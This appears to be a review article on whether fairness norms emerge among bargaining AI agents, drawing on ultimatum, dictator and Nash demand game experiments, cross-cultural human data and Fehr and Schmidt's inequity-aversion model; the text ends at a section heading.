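# Do fairness norms emerge among bargaining AI agents? Ultimatum-game experiments, inequity-aversion models and agent-based simulations

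## The question and the games used to test it

AI agents have begun to divide computing time, budgets and the gains from trade among themselves. People in the same position often settle on something close to half each, and often refuse a much smaller share even though refusing leaves them with nothing. A population has a fairness norm when its members make near-equal offers and expect a stingy offer to be refused or otherwise sanctioned. Researchers study whether such a norm emerges and lasts among bargaining AI agents when nobody trains it into them. Most of the tools come from economics, where experimenters have run the same few bargaining games with people since the early 1980s, and from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population.

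In *SCARCE* (2026), a test environment for coding agents, each agent has to rebuild a program within a private deadline and budget, and all of them must negotiate for time on a single machine. Suppose two such agents have ten hours to divide and one proposes the split. It might offer five because it values an equal division for its own sake, because it expects the other agent to reject anything less, or because both are so used to equal splits that any other proposal would only cause a clash. The negotiation log would look the same in all three cases. But the agents would behave differently once something in their situation changed, and simple games let researchers make such changes one at a time.

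### The rules

In the ultimatum game, a proposer makes one offer to split a total, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, the two divide the total as proposed, and if it rejects, both get nothing. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) uses the usual notation, in which the total is 1, p is the offer, and q is the responder's acceptance threshold, the smallest offer it will take. If p ≥ q, the responder gets p and the proposer keeps 1 − p. For example, if the total is ten units and the proposer offers 3, then p = 0.3. A responder with a threshold of 2 (q = 0.2) accepts, so the proposer keeps 7 and the responder gets 3. A responder with a threshold of 4 (q = 0.4) rejects, and both get 0.

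Experimenters normally have people play once, with an anonymous partner. Bicchieri (2005) explains in *A taste for fairness* that if the partners will meet again, a purely selfish proposer may give generously in the hope of being treated generously later, and a purely selfish responder may refuse early offers to get better ones. One-shot play removes both motives. The agents in *SCARCE*, by contrast, can meet over a series of tasks, and they develop allocation rules based on reciprocity, reputation and precedent, so an even split there would be weak evidence that any of them cared about fairness.

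In the dictator game, the responder cannot reject the offer. The proposer divides the ten units, and the division is final. If the proposer keeps 8, the other player gets 2. A payoff-only agent, meaning one whose reward or fitness is its own material payoff with no fairness term, keeps all ten. Fear of rejection cannot explain any amount a proposer gives away in this game.

In the Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash, neither player controls the resource. Both state a claim at the same time. If the claims add up to no more than the total, each player gets what it claimed; otherwise, both get nothing. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, uses a resource of ten and allows claims of 3, 5 or 7. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

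| First player claims | Second claims 3 | Second claims 5 | Second claims 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Three pairs of claims add up to exactly ten: 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 7 and 3. These are the game's Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own claim. If both players claim 5, for example, a player who switched to 3 would get 3, and one who switched to 7 would get 0. Two claims of 3 are not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its claim to 7 and still receive it. Self-interest in this game is therefore as compatible with an unequal split as with an equal one.

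### The smallest offer, and all the others

Traditional theory makes a much more precise prediction for the ultimatum game. It uses backward induction, which solves a game from the last move to the first. Suppose the total is ten and offers are whole units from 1 to 10. The responder, who moves last and cares only about its own payoff, accepts an offer of 1 because rejecting it would leave it with 0. It accepts every larger offer for the same reason. A proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 9, since any larger offer would leave it with less. The smaller the unit, the smaller the predicted offer. In Bicchieri's version, $10 can be divided into cents, so the proposer offers one cent and keeps $9.99. If any fraction is possible, the predicted offer is p = 0, which the responder accepts because refusing would gain it nothing.

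Game theorists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires each player's strategy to be a best reply at every point in the game, including points that actual play never reaches. Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement, and in this game every possible split can be a Nash equilibrium outcome.

When the proposer's offer equals the responder's threshold, neither player can gain by changing its choice alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both are 5. The proposer would lose a unit by offering 6 and would lose everything by offering 4, because the responder would reject it. The responder would lose its 5 units by raising its threshold to 6 and would gain nothing by lowering it, because the offer would still be 5. The same is true when both are 2 or both are 8. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) uses a total of 40 and offers from 1 to 40,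 and all forty matching pairs are Nash equilibria. Only the pair in which both equal 1 is subgame-perfect.

The equal split depends on responders holding out for 5, a threshold that is never tested while every proposer offers 5. Backward induction rules this outcome out, because a responder that cares only about its payoff would accept an offer of 1 rather than get nothing. That objection is a good one for players who reason their way through the game but, as Gale and colleagues argue, a poor one for agents that learn by trial and error. A high threshold lowers a responder's payoff only when a low offer arrives. If 99 proposers in a hundred offer 5 and one offers 2, a responder that refuses the 2 loses an average of 0.02 units per game compared with one that accepts everything. Pressure that weak may not overcome the small random errors in how responders learn, so the threshold can persist.

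A fair split among agents that care only about their own payoffs would therefore contradict backward induction but not self-interest. But the existence of many equilibria doesn't explain why a population would settle on offers of half when offers of a fifth would also be an equilibrium. Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, argue that among people a social norm determines which equilibrium is selected. On their account, players bring habits from everyday bargaining into the laboratory, and those habits happen to be at or near an equilibrium of the laboratory game. An AI agent has no such everyday experience, so any habit of offering half must come from somewhere else.

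### Three reasons to offer half

An agent has a fair preference if fairness is one of its own goals. Economists usually model this preference as inequity aversion, meaning that unequal payoffs lower a player's utility even when they favour that player. An agent with strong enough inequity aversion also gives half in the dictator game, where no one can punish it for keeping everything.

A proposer can make fair offers without caring about fairness. For example, a proposer that cares only about its own payoff might have ten units to split with responders, some of whom refuse anything below 5 while the rest accept 2. Offering 5 always earns it 5, while offering 2 earns it 8 if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise. If a share s of responders would refuse 2, that offer earns 8(1 − s) on average, which is less than 5 when s exceeds 3/8. So a completely selfish proposer offers half when more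 than 37.5% of responders would refuse the low offer. If responders couldn't refuse, it would offer nothing. Offers alone are therefore weak evidence of whether proposers care about fairness, but much better evidence of what they expect responders to do.

A fair convention holds because agents' expectations match. In the demand game, an agent claims 5 because it expects the other to claim 5; if it expected 7, its best claim would be 3. No one has to give anything up to maintain the convention, because clashing claims automatically leave both sides with nothing. Fairness is harder to sustain in the ultimatum game, where the responder must be ready, or at least seem ready, to turn down a real gain.

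The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* distinguishes conventions, which are in each individual's immediate interest to follow once others do, from social norms, which almost never are. People follow a social norm because they expect that enough others conform, and that enough others expect them to conform and may punish them if they don't. Bicchieri infers that a person with a stable preference for fair outcomes should act much the same across situations, whereas a norm-follower's behaviour should change when these expectations change.

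A run of equal splits is therefore not enough to show that AI agents have a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work on societies of language-model agents, some of which treated convergence in behaviour as an emergent norm. Its remedy is to ask each agent privately, every round, what it expects the others to do and what it believes they think it should do, without treating the answers as human-like mental states. The answers help, but they are outputs of the same model and may have little to do with what drives its offers. A more convincing test is to change what an agent has reason to expect and see whether its offers change.

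### What "without being trained in" can mean

An AI agent can become fair in more than one way, and only some of those ways involve someone training it to be fair.

Fairness is built in when a designer writes it into the reward. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives agents playing the ultimatum game an explicit fairness objective alongside their own payoff. The agents learn by Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings and updates it by trial and error. As the pressure towards fairness rises, the responder's strategy moves first in one direction and then in the other.

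Fairness is inherited when an agent learns it from human data or from post-training, the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites evidence that fairness in language-model bargaining comes from the initial training on text, and that fine-tuning a negotiating agent purely for reward destroyed the symmetry between the two sides.

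Fairness is emergent when interaction among payoff-only agents produces it. The clearest candidates are simple learners with no human data. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a two-player ultimatum game between Q-learners in which fairness emerges markedly when the agents value both past experience and future reward. Such agents have a low learning rate (written η here, but α in the review and most work on Q-learning), so new results overwrite old ones slowly, and a high discount factor (γ), so later rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones.

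A language model may offer 5 out of 10 without being told to be fair. This shows fairness without training if "not trained in" means "not built in", but not if it means "not inherited", because the model has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who split things evenly. Only agents whose fairness was neither built in nor inherited can support the claim that bargaining itself produced it. The source also affects how the behavior might change, since further training that rewards winning could erode an inherited habit, while an emergent one depends on conditions such as how much the agents remember and whom they meet.

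A designer can also influence the result by limiting the agents' choices. The hybrid-population study lets proposers make only a low offer or a high, fair one, and O'Connor's demand game allows three claims, one of which is an exactly equal share. These simplifications make a model tractable, but they give the agents a fair option that they would have to find for themselves if they could choose any value between 0 and 1.

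### Simulated populations and stability

Many of the claims about emergence rest on agent-based simulation. The researcher gives each simulated agent a rule for acting and a rule for changing its behaviour, lets the agents interact many times, and observes what pattern the population forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) quotes the modeller Joshua Epstein's motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Growing a norm in a simulation shows that certain conditions are enough to produce it, but other conditions might produce it too, so growing it does not guarantee an explanation. The cause of the behaviour within each agent also remains open. O'Connor points out that evolutionary models explain why a behaviour spreads, and that anything that causes the behaviour, whether a feeling of guilt or a fixed rule,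 would serve equally well.

A fairness norm that emerges may not last. It is stable to the extent that it survives mutation (random changes of strategy), newcomers who never learned it, selfish invaders, lost memory, or further training of the agents. A norm can survive a few invaders but collapse when there are many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on norms gives the example of a strictly honest community. A single thief who moved in would face hostility and perhaps expulsion, but a large band of thieves could destroy the norm, because residents would stop expecting honesty and then have no reason to be honest themselves.

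Mathematical work defines stability more exactly. A rest point is a state the population will not leave unless something disturbs it, which is a weak kind of stability. An asymptotic attractor is a state to which the population returns after any small enough push. Gale and colleagues use both terms, and in their model every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, so being a rest point does not favour a fair split over an unfair one. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) instead measures how large a push it takes to leave each convention in a Nash demand game. It computes the easiest way for agents' departures from the convention to tip the population into another one. The convention that is hardest to leave is stochastically stable, which roughly means that the population spends most of its time there in the long run if departures are rare.

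The time allowed for learning matters as much as force. Binmore and Swierzbinski simulate a population of ultimatum players dividing $40, in which proposers start by offering about $33. Offers barely change for some 5,000 rounds, then eventually fall to $10. An observer who stopped after 1,000 rounds would have recorded a stable norm of very generous offers, yet laboratory experimenters commonly regard about ten rounds as ample time to learn.

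## Setting the human benchmark

People in different societies play the ultimatum game differently. University students who propose a split usually offer 40% to 50% of the total, and student responders refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. Among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, the most common offer is 15% and responders nearly always accept. Anyone who claims that AI agents bargain "like people" therefore has to specify which people and compare both offers and refusals.

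### Students in laboratories

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first ultimatum experiment, in which 21 pairs divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, says that seven of the proposers offered exactly half and that the mean offer was 37%. Responders refused two offers, one of them 1.20 marks out of 4. When the subjects played again a week later, only two proposers offered half, the mean offer fell to 32%, and responders refused five of the 21 offers. With practice, proposers moved somewhat closer to what backward induction predicts, but responders did not.

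Many laboratories then repeated the experiment. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers, excluding games played for hypothetical money and games that allowed only two or three possible offers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. Mean offers varied much less between experiments than rejection rates did, with standard deviations of about 6 and 11 percentage points respectively. Rejection rates ranged from zero to 40%.

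Part of that spread comes from how experimenters put the question. In most experiments the responder answers an actual offer, but in others the responder has to name a threshold before seeing any offer, which economists call the strategy method. Other things equal, Oosterbeek and colleagues found rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher with the strategy method, a gap nearly as large as the average rejection rate. A researcher who asks an AI responder for its threshold and compares the answer with people's replies to real offers could easily mistake this gap for a difference between machines and humans. Experience matters less, as proposers playing for the first or only time offered about 3 points more than those who had played before.

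Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) ran the same ultimatum game with students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo to see whether they played alike. Offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel. The team also ran a market experiment in each city. Its results did not differ between cities, so they ruled out language, currency and the experimenters as the cause of the differences in offers. Refusals were not more common where offers were lower, which suggests that proposers and responders in each city roughly agreed on what was acceptable.

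Oosterbeek and colleagues object that one city cannot represent a country. Two American cities might differ as much as Pittsburgh and Jerusalem do, and a later comparison found higher offers in Japan than in the United States. In their pooled data, offers do not differ significantly between world regions. Refusal rates do, though the evidence is thin. For a given offer and method, responders in Asia refused about 13 percentage points more often than responders in the eastern United States, while responders in the western United States refused about 7 points less often than those in the east.

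### Fifteen small-scale societies

Nearly all of these subjects were students, who may be more like one another than like other people. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues therefore ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers (*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, 2005). There, 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's local wages. The table covers eight of the societies.

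| Society | Mean offer | Most common offer | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20* | 3 of 8* |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
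| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

*The researcher in Lamalera showed responders invented offers of 10% to 50%, because real proposers there offered so much.

Proposers in every society usually offered more than the smallest possible amount, contrary to the textbook prediction. In about half of the societies, however, responders behaved much as a payoff-only agent would. More than three-quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30% of the total, and responders rejected just one. The Hadza also made low offers, but they rejected nearly half of the lowest. A low average offer can therefore occur in a population that accepts low offers or in one that often rejects them.

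The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. Henrich and colleagues connect this with gift-giving in Melanesia, where accepting a large gift creates a debt, and an unpaid debt puts the receiver in a subordinate position. On their reading, people have a reason to refuse very generous offers. The strategy-method experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled could not have detected this pattern, because they all asked responders for a single threshold q and treated them as accepting every offer above it.

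Two features of economic life account for 47% of the variation in mean offers between societies. Offers were higher where people depended more on cooperating with others outside the family, and where markets and larger settlements mattered more. Within a group, age, sex, wealth and schooling predicted almost nothing about individuals' offers. The field researchers ranked the societies on the two features by lining themselves up in order and swapping places until they agreed, so the rankings are partly subjective. Data from fifteen societies also can't show which way the causation runs.

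Offers can differ surprisingly even between groups that live in the same community. Achuar and Quichua people in one Ecuadorian community intermarry and see each other often. The researcher paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same mix of responders and the same actual risk of refusal. Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%, so the difference must come from what the proposers wanted or what they believed about that risk.

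### When a refusal costs a month's pay

A student who refuses two dollars out of ten gives up very little. If people refuse low offers only because it costs little to express annoyance, refusals should disappear as the sums grow. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron (1999) tested this in Indonesia with stakes of up to three times the average participant's monthly spending. Proposers offered about the same share as before, while responders became more willing to accept a given share. Slonim and Roth (1998) raised the stakes by a factor of 25 in the Slovak Republic. Again, the offered share hardly changed and refusals became less common.

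Proposers in these experiments seldom make very low offers, so there are few chances to see whether anyone refuses one when a lot of money is at stake. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) nudged proposers in Indian villages towards low offers and varied the stakes by a factor of 1,000. The largest sum was about a year's income. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the experiment, responders refused only one of 24 offers at that level, but more than a quarter at the next level down, about a month's income.

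So people do trade fairness against money, but most of them give in only when the sum is large. Someone who refuses 20% of a year's income gives up about ten weeks' pay. Henrich and colleagues wrote in 2005 that earlier studies had largely settled the worry about stakes. That claim was too strong for responders, but it holds up reasonably well for proposers, whose percentage offers fall only modestly even over very large ranges of stakes.

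An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of a day's wages. Points in a prompt may carry no stakes, and a reward in training matters only relative to the agent's other rewards. The human results suggest a test that doesn't require converting human stakes into AI ones. Researchers can raise the total while holding the percentage offered constant, and see whether agents refuse less often.

### Pulling the motives apart

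The dictator game separates generosity from fear of refusal. In the ultimatum game, students offer 40% to 45% on average, and the most common offer is half. In the dictator game, they usually give 20% to 30% on average, and the most common gift is nothing. Much of the students' apparent generosity is therefore a response to the other player's power to refuse, but not all of it.

The same comparison gave different results in three of the societies Henrich and colleagues studied, where few or no people gave zero in dictator games. The Orma, Kenyan herders, gave 31%, which is 70% of their mean ultimatum offer. The Hadza gave 20%, or 60% of their mean ultimatum offer, and the Tsimane gave 32%, or 86%. Tsimane responders had refused none of the 70 ultimatum offers, so it makes sense that removing their right to refuse changed little.

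Responders need a different test, because they might refuse an offer either because they dislike the unequal result or because they are angry at the person who proposed it. Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, told some responders that a random device had chosen the split. Responders were willing to accept less from the device than from a proposer who stood to gain. In both cases, another participant received the remaining money. This matters because if a computer had kept the rest, no person would have come out ahead, and a responder who cared only about inequality between people would also have had less reason to refuse.

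Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept the proposer human and gave each proposer two possible offers. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and the other varied from game to game.

| Proposer's other option (proposer, responder) | Responders who rejected 8, 2 |
|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 44% |
| 2, 8 | 27% |
| 8, 2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 10, 0 | 9% |

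In every row, the responder can accept 2 and leave 8 for the proposer, or reject the split and leave both with nothing. If responders cared only about the final payoffs, the four percentages would be equal. Rejections were almost five times as common when the proposer had passed over an equal split as when the only alternative was worse for the responder. Yet 18% of responders still rejected the split when the proposer had no choice, so dislike of the unequal outcome plays a part too. An AI responder that rejects 2 out of 10 equally often in all four games might be reacting to the number alone. Even if its rejection rate matched the human rate in one game, it would not reproduce the human pattern across all four.

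People also bargain differently when their view of who deserves what changes, even if the payoffs stay the same. Henrich and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that when students competed in a trivia contest for the role of proposer, the winners offered less and responders accepted less. Describing the proposer as a seller setting a price moves the mean offer by around 10% of the total.

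Competition can produce extreme inequality without anyone becoming more selfish. In the market experiment that Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues ran in four cities, nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only the best one. Within a few rounds the responder was getting nearly everything. A proposer who wants an equal split can't bring one about, because if someone else offers 9 out of 10, an offer of 5 earns nothing and leaves the result just as unequal. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion therefore predicts the same outcome even for proposers who dislike inequality. For the same reason, a lopsided split in a market of AI agents would be poor evidence that the agents lack a preference for fairness.

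### Habits from repeated life

Sceptics reply that none of this shows a taste for fairness. Almost nobody plays anonymous one-shot games outside a laboratory, so subjects may only be following the everyday bargaining habits that Binmore and Swierzbinski describe. The field studies give this some support. In Lamalera, whale hunters divide each catch by detailed rules, and 63% of proposers there offered exactly half. Aché hunters share their meat equally among other households, and their offers were close to half. The Hadza share too, but they complain about it, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak meat into camp.

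A group's behaviour also changes with its circumstances faster than we would expect if it reflected a deep-seated taste. Hadza people in the largest camp offered 40% on average, while those in smaller camps offered 27%, although people move between camps all the time. Sangu farmers in Tanzania refused five of 20 offers and Sangu herders refused one of 20, yet many Sangu switch between farming and herding during their lives.

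The usual reply is that subjects can tell an anonymous one-shot game from a repeated one. In *The Nature of Human Altruism*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) had responders play both with and without a public record of their past decisions. Most demanded more when future proposers could see the record, as people would if they understood the value of a tough reputation. They still refused low offers when there was no record, so they can't have confused the two games. A blind habit of offering half also doesn't easily explain why students give so much less in the dictator game, or why responders react so differently to the same 8–2 split depending on the proposer's alternatives.

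The reply rebuts the claim that subjects misunderstand the game, but it doesn't rule out that they acquired their dispositions through repeated dealings in everyday life. A person can learn to resent stingy offers in a village where resentment is useful, and then feel real resentment at one from a stranger. Evolutionary explanations are similar but cover a longer period. The human benchmark therefore describes players with a long history of bargaining. A payoff-only learner that starts from random behaviour has no such history, so a fair comparison would let it learn for a long time in the kind of repeated dealings from which people may have got their habits before testing it in a one-shot game.

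### A benchmark in four parts

For a study of AI agents, the human evidence comes down to four measurements.

| Measurement | University students | Fifteen small-scale societies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean offer | 40–45% | 39%, averaged across societies |
| Most common offer | 50% | 15–50% |
| Rejection of low offers | about half, at 20% | at 20% or less: 0 of 5 (Tsimane), 1 of 10 (Machiguenga), 9 of 21 (Hadza) |
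| Range of group means | 40–50% in industrialised societies | 25–57% |

The averages in the first row are almost the same, which is misleading because no single number describes the fifteen societies. An AI population that offers 39% might resemble students, the Gnau, or no particular group. The most common offer is also useful, because a mean of 40% can come from everyone offering 40%, or from most proposers offering half while a few offer almost nothing. Variation between groups matters as much as the averages. If a researcher trains twenty separate populations of agents and all twenty settle on 50%, the agents are more uniform than people are, and something in the design may have caused this.

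The rejection rate at each offer is the hardest of the four to measure, because fair proposers rarely make low offers. Aché responders refused none of 51 offers, but only two of those offers were as low as 20%, so their responses to low offers are largely unknown. Researchers can easily avoid this problem with AI agents by presenting every offer from zero to the whole total many times and recording each answer separately, instead of asking for one threshold. This would also detect refusals of generous offers. The human comparison should come from experiments that used the same method.

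We need these rejection rates even to interpret the offers. Suppose responders always accept half of the total, but accept 40% of it 95 times in 100, 30% of it 80 times, 20% of it 50 times and 10% of it 20 times. On average, a proposer then keeps 50% of the total by offering half, 57% (0.95 × 60%) by offering 40%, 56% by offering 30%, 40% by offering 20% and 18% by offering 10%. The most profitable offer is 40%, which is almost exactly what people offer on average in the pooled experiments. A completely selfish proposer that knew these acceptance rates would therefore offer 40% and pass any test of fairness based on offers alone.

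Henrich and colleagues made this calculation for the societies where their data on refusals allowed it, and compared the most profitable offer with the mean offer. The mean offer was higher in every one of these societies, and clearly so in about half. Ordinary risk aversion could not explain the excess. Even in the mildest case that needed explaining, the Shona of Zimbabwe, proposers would have had to value an even chance of winning about $9 at only four cents. But pessimism about refusals could explain it, so the excess doesn't prove generosity. In six societies, the mean offer was just above what a proposer would choose after assuming the worst about refusals that the data allowed.

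An AI proposer may be just as badly informed about its responders. Researchers should therefore measure which offers it expects them to accept, or tell it the true rejection rates, before interpreting a generous offer.

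## Fitting a model of inequity aversion

Rejection rates describe what responders do in one game. To predict what the same players would do in a different game, researchers need a model of what the players want. In the most influential model, from *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) assume that some people care only about their own payoff, while others will also give up money to make payoffs more equal. They use two numbers to describe each player's aversion to inequality.

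### The utility function

In a two-player game, player i receives xᵢ and the other player receives xⱼ. Player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The envy weight α multiplies the amount by which the player is behind, and the guilt weight β multiplies the amount by which it is ahead. If a player with α = 1 and β = 0.25 gets 3 and the other gets 7, its utility is 3 − 1 × 4 = −1, which is lower than the 0 it would have if both got nothing. With the payoffs reversed, its utility is 7 − 0.25 × 4 = 6.

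Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead doesn't mind whether it keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. With β = 1, it would be willing to throw a dollar away to shrink its lead, which they consider implausible. They put no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

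With n players, each player compares itself with every other player and averages the gaps:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all the other players. Inequality among those others does not enter the formula.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that players compare themselves with everyone else in the experiment and regard equal payoffs as fair. That is reasonable for strangers who enter a laboratory as equals, but less obviously so for an AI agent that buys for one company from an agent that sells for another. Payoffs could mean the agents' rewards or the companies' profits, and a split that is equal on one measure may be unequal on the other. Researchers have to decide which measure to use before they estimate the model.

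### From weights to offers and refusals

Suppose the total is 1 and the proposer offers p, which is no more than half. A responder that accepts gets p and ends up 1 − 2p behind the proposer, so its utility is p − α(1 − 2p). If it rejects, both players get 0 and its utility is 0. It therefore accepts when

p − α(1 − 2p) ≥ 0, or equivalently p ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold q. It is 0 when α = 0, 0.2 when α = 1/3 and 0.3 when α = 0.75. It approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it. When the offer is above half, the responder gets more than the proposer, and its utility is p − β(2p − 1), which is positive for every β below 1. Responders in the model therefore accept all such offers, so the model cannot describe the Au and Gnau, who often refused them.

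Solving the formula for α gives α = q/(1 − 2q), which converts an observed threshold q into an envy weight. The envy weight rises steeply as the threshold approaches one half. Thresholds of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.49 give weights of 2, 4.5 and 24.5. A few agents with thresholds near one half can therefore dominate an average of α, so it is safer to compare agents by their thresholds.

A proposer whose offer of p (up to half) is accepted has utility (1 − p) − β(1 − 2p), which equals 1 − β + (2β − 1)p. If β is above 1/2, this rises with p, so the proposer offers half even to a responder that would accept much less. It never offers more than half, because that would leave it with less money and a less equal result. If β is below 1/2, utility falls as p rises, so the proposer offers exactly q if it knows the responder's threshold. If it doesn't, it has to weigh the gain from a lower offer against the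 greater risk of refusal.

### The original calibration

Fehr and Schmidt chose four envy weights to match refusals in earlier ultimatum experiments. The first three columns below are theirs, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Envy weight α | Share of responders | Threshold q | Responders who accept an offer of q | Expected payoff from offering q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
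| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | 100% | 0.56 |

A selfish proposer that knows these shares but can't tell which kind of responder it faces does best by offering 1/3. Nine responders in ten accept, so it earns 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60 on average. If the most envious group, which rejects offers below 4/9, made up more than a sixth of responders, the proposer would earn more by offering 4/9.

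Fehr and Schmidt assign guilt weights (β) of 0, 0.25 and 0.6 to 30%, 30% and 40% of proposers. These groups offer 1/3, 4/9 and 1/2 respectively. The middle group only slightly prefers offering 4/9, which brings an expected utility of 0.528, to offering 1/3, which brings 0.525.

Anyone who copies the calibration into a simulation should take the offers from the paper's table of preference types, because the paper's equation for the best offer rounds 1/3 and 4/9 down to 0.3 and 0.4. An offer of 0.3 is just below the threshold of responders with α = 1, so only 60% of responders accept it, and a selfish proposer earns 0.42 on average instead of the 0.60 from offering 1/3.

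The calibration reproduces human offers better than human refusals. It implies a mean offer of 43%, close to the 40% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found in their pooled experiments. But it implies that responders refuse only 3% of offers, compared with 16% in the pooled experiments, because refusals occur only when the most envious tenth of responders meet the 30% of proposers who offer 1/3. For an offer of 20%, the model instead overestimates refusals, since 70% of its responders would refuse, compared with about half of students.

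Fehr and Schmidt then asked whether the same distribution fits other games. In a public-good game, players decide how much to put into a common fund. Each contribution benefits everyone but returns less to the contributor than they put in. In a typical version with four players, one player with β below 1/2 is enough to stop all contributions. The chance that a random group has no such player is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so almost everyone should contribute nothing. In the final rounds of the experiments they collected, 73% of people contributed nothing. When players can pay to punish each other, the model implies that about 61% of groups could sustain full contributions. In the one experiment available, roughly 80% of people contributed everything.

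### Rival models

The leading alternatives differ in what they assume people compare and respond to. *ERC* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000) assumes that a player compares its payoff with the group's average, not with each other player's payoff. *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) assumes that people reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) assumes that people care about the total payoff and whoever is worst off, but withdraw that concern from players who have misbehaved.

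Two situations distinguish all four models. In the first, a responder gets an offer of 2 out of 10, either from a random device or from a proposer who chose it. In the second, only two of three players have contributed to a common fund, and a contributor can pay to punish one of the other players.

| Model | Device offers 2 of 10 | Proposer chooses to offer 2 of 10 | Whom a contributor punishes |
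|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | rejects if α > 1/3 | rejects if α > 1/3 | the non-contributor |
| Bolton and Ockenfels | same answer in both cases | same answer in both cases | either, indifferently |
| Rabin | accepts | may reject | no prediction, as the model covers two players |
| Charness and Rabin | accepts | may reject | the non-contributor |

The first two models make different predictions about punishment. Suppose two contributors have 8 each, a non-contributor has 14, and a contributor can pay 1 to take 6 away from someone. Punishing the non-contributor leaves payoffs of 7, 8 and 8, while punishing the other contributor leaves 7, 2 and 14. The punisher has 7 and the group average is 7.67 in both cases, so a player who compares its payoff only with the average has no reason to prefer one target. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player compares its payoff with each of the others.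 Punishing the non-contributor changes the punisher's utility from 8 − 3α to 7 − α, an improvement whenever α exceeds 1/2, while punishing the other contributor always lowers it. People mostly punish non-contributors, which favours Fehr and Schmidt's model here.

All four models have difficulty explaining how people respond to the random device. In Blount's experiment, some responders rejected unequal offers even from the device, but responders demanded more when a person had chosen the offer. A pure theory of intentions cannot explain the first result, and a pure theory of outcomes cannot explain the second. Fehr and Schmidt answer that α can stand for anger at bad intentions as well as dislike of inequality. This preserves the formula, but the same person then needs one α for devices and another for people. Researchers who fit α to an AI responder should therefore estimate it separately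 for chosen and random offers.

In the dictator game, Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that dictators give half if β is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below, yet in one experiment they cite, about 60% of dictators gave something in between. They suggest making guilt grow more than proportionally with the gap, so that dictators give until the remaining gap bothers them too little to give more, but this makes the model more complicated. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, by contrast, a very small departure from equality barely lowers a player's utility, so a dictator who values money never gives exactly half, though many real dictators do.

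### Do the weights describe individuals?

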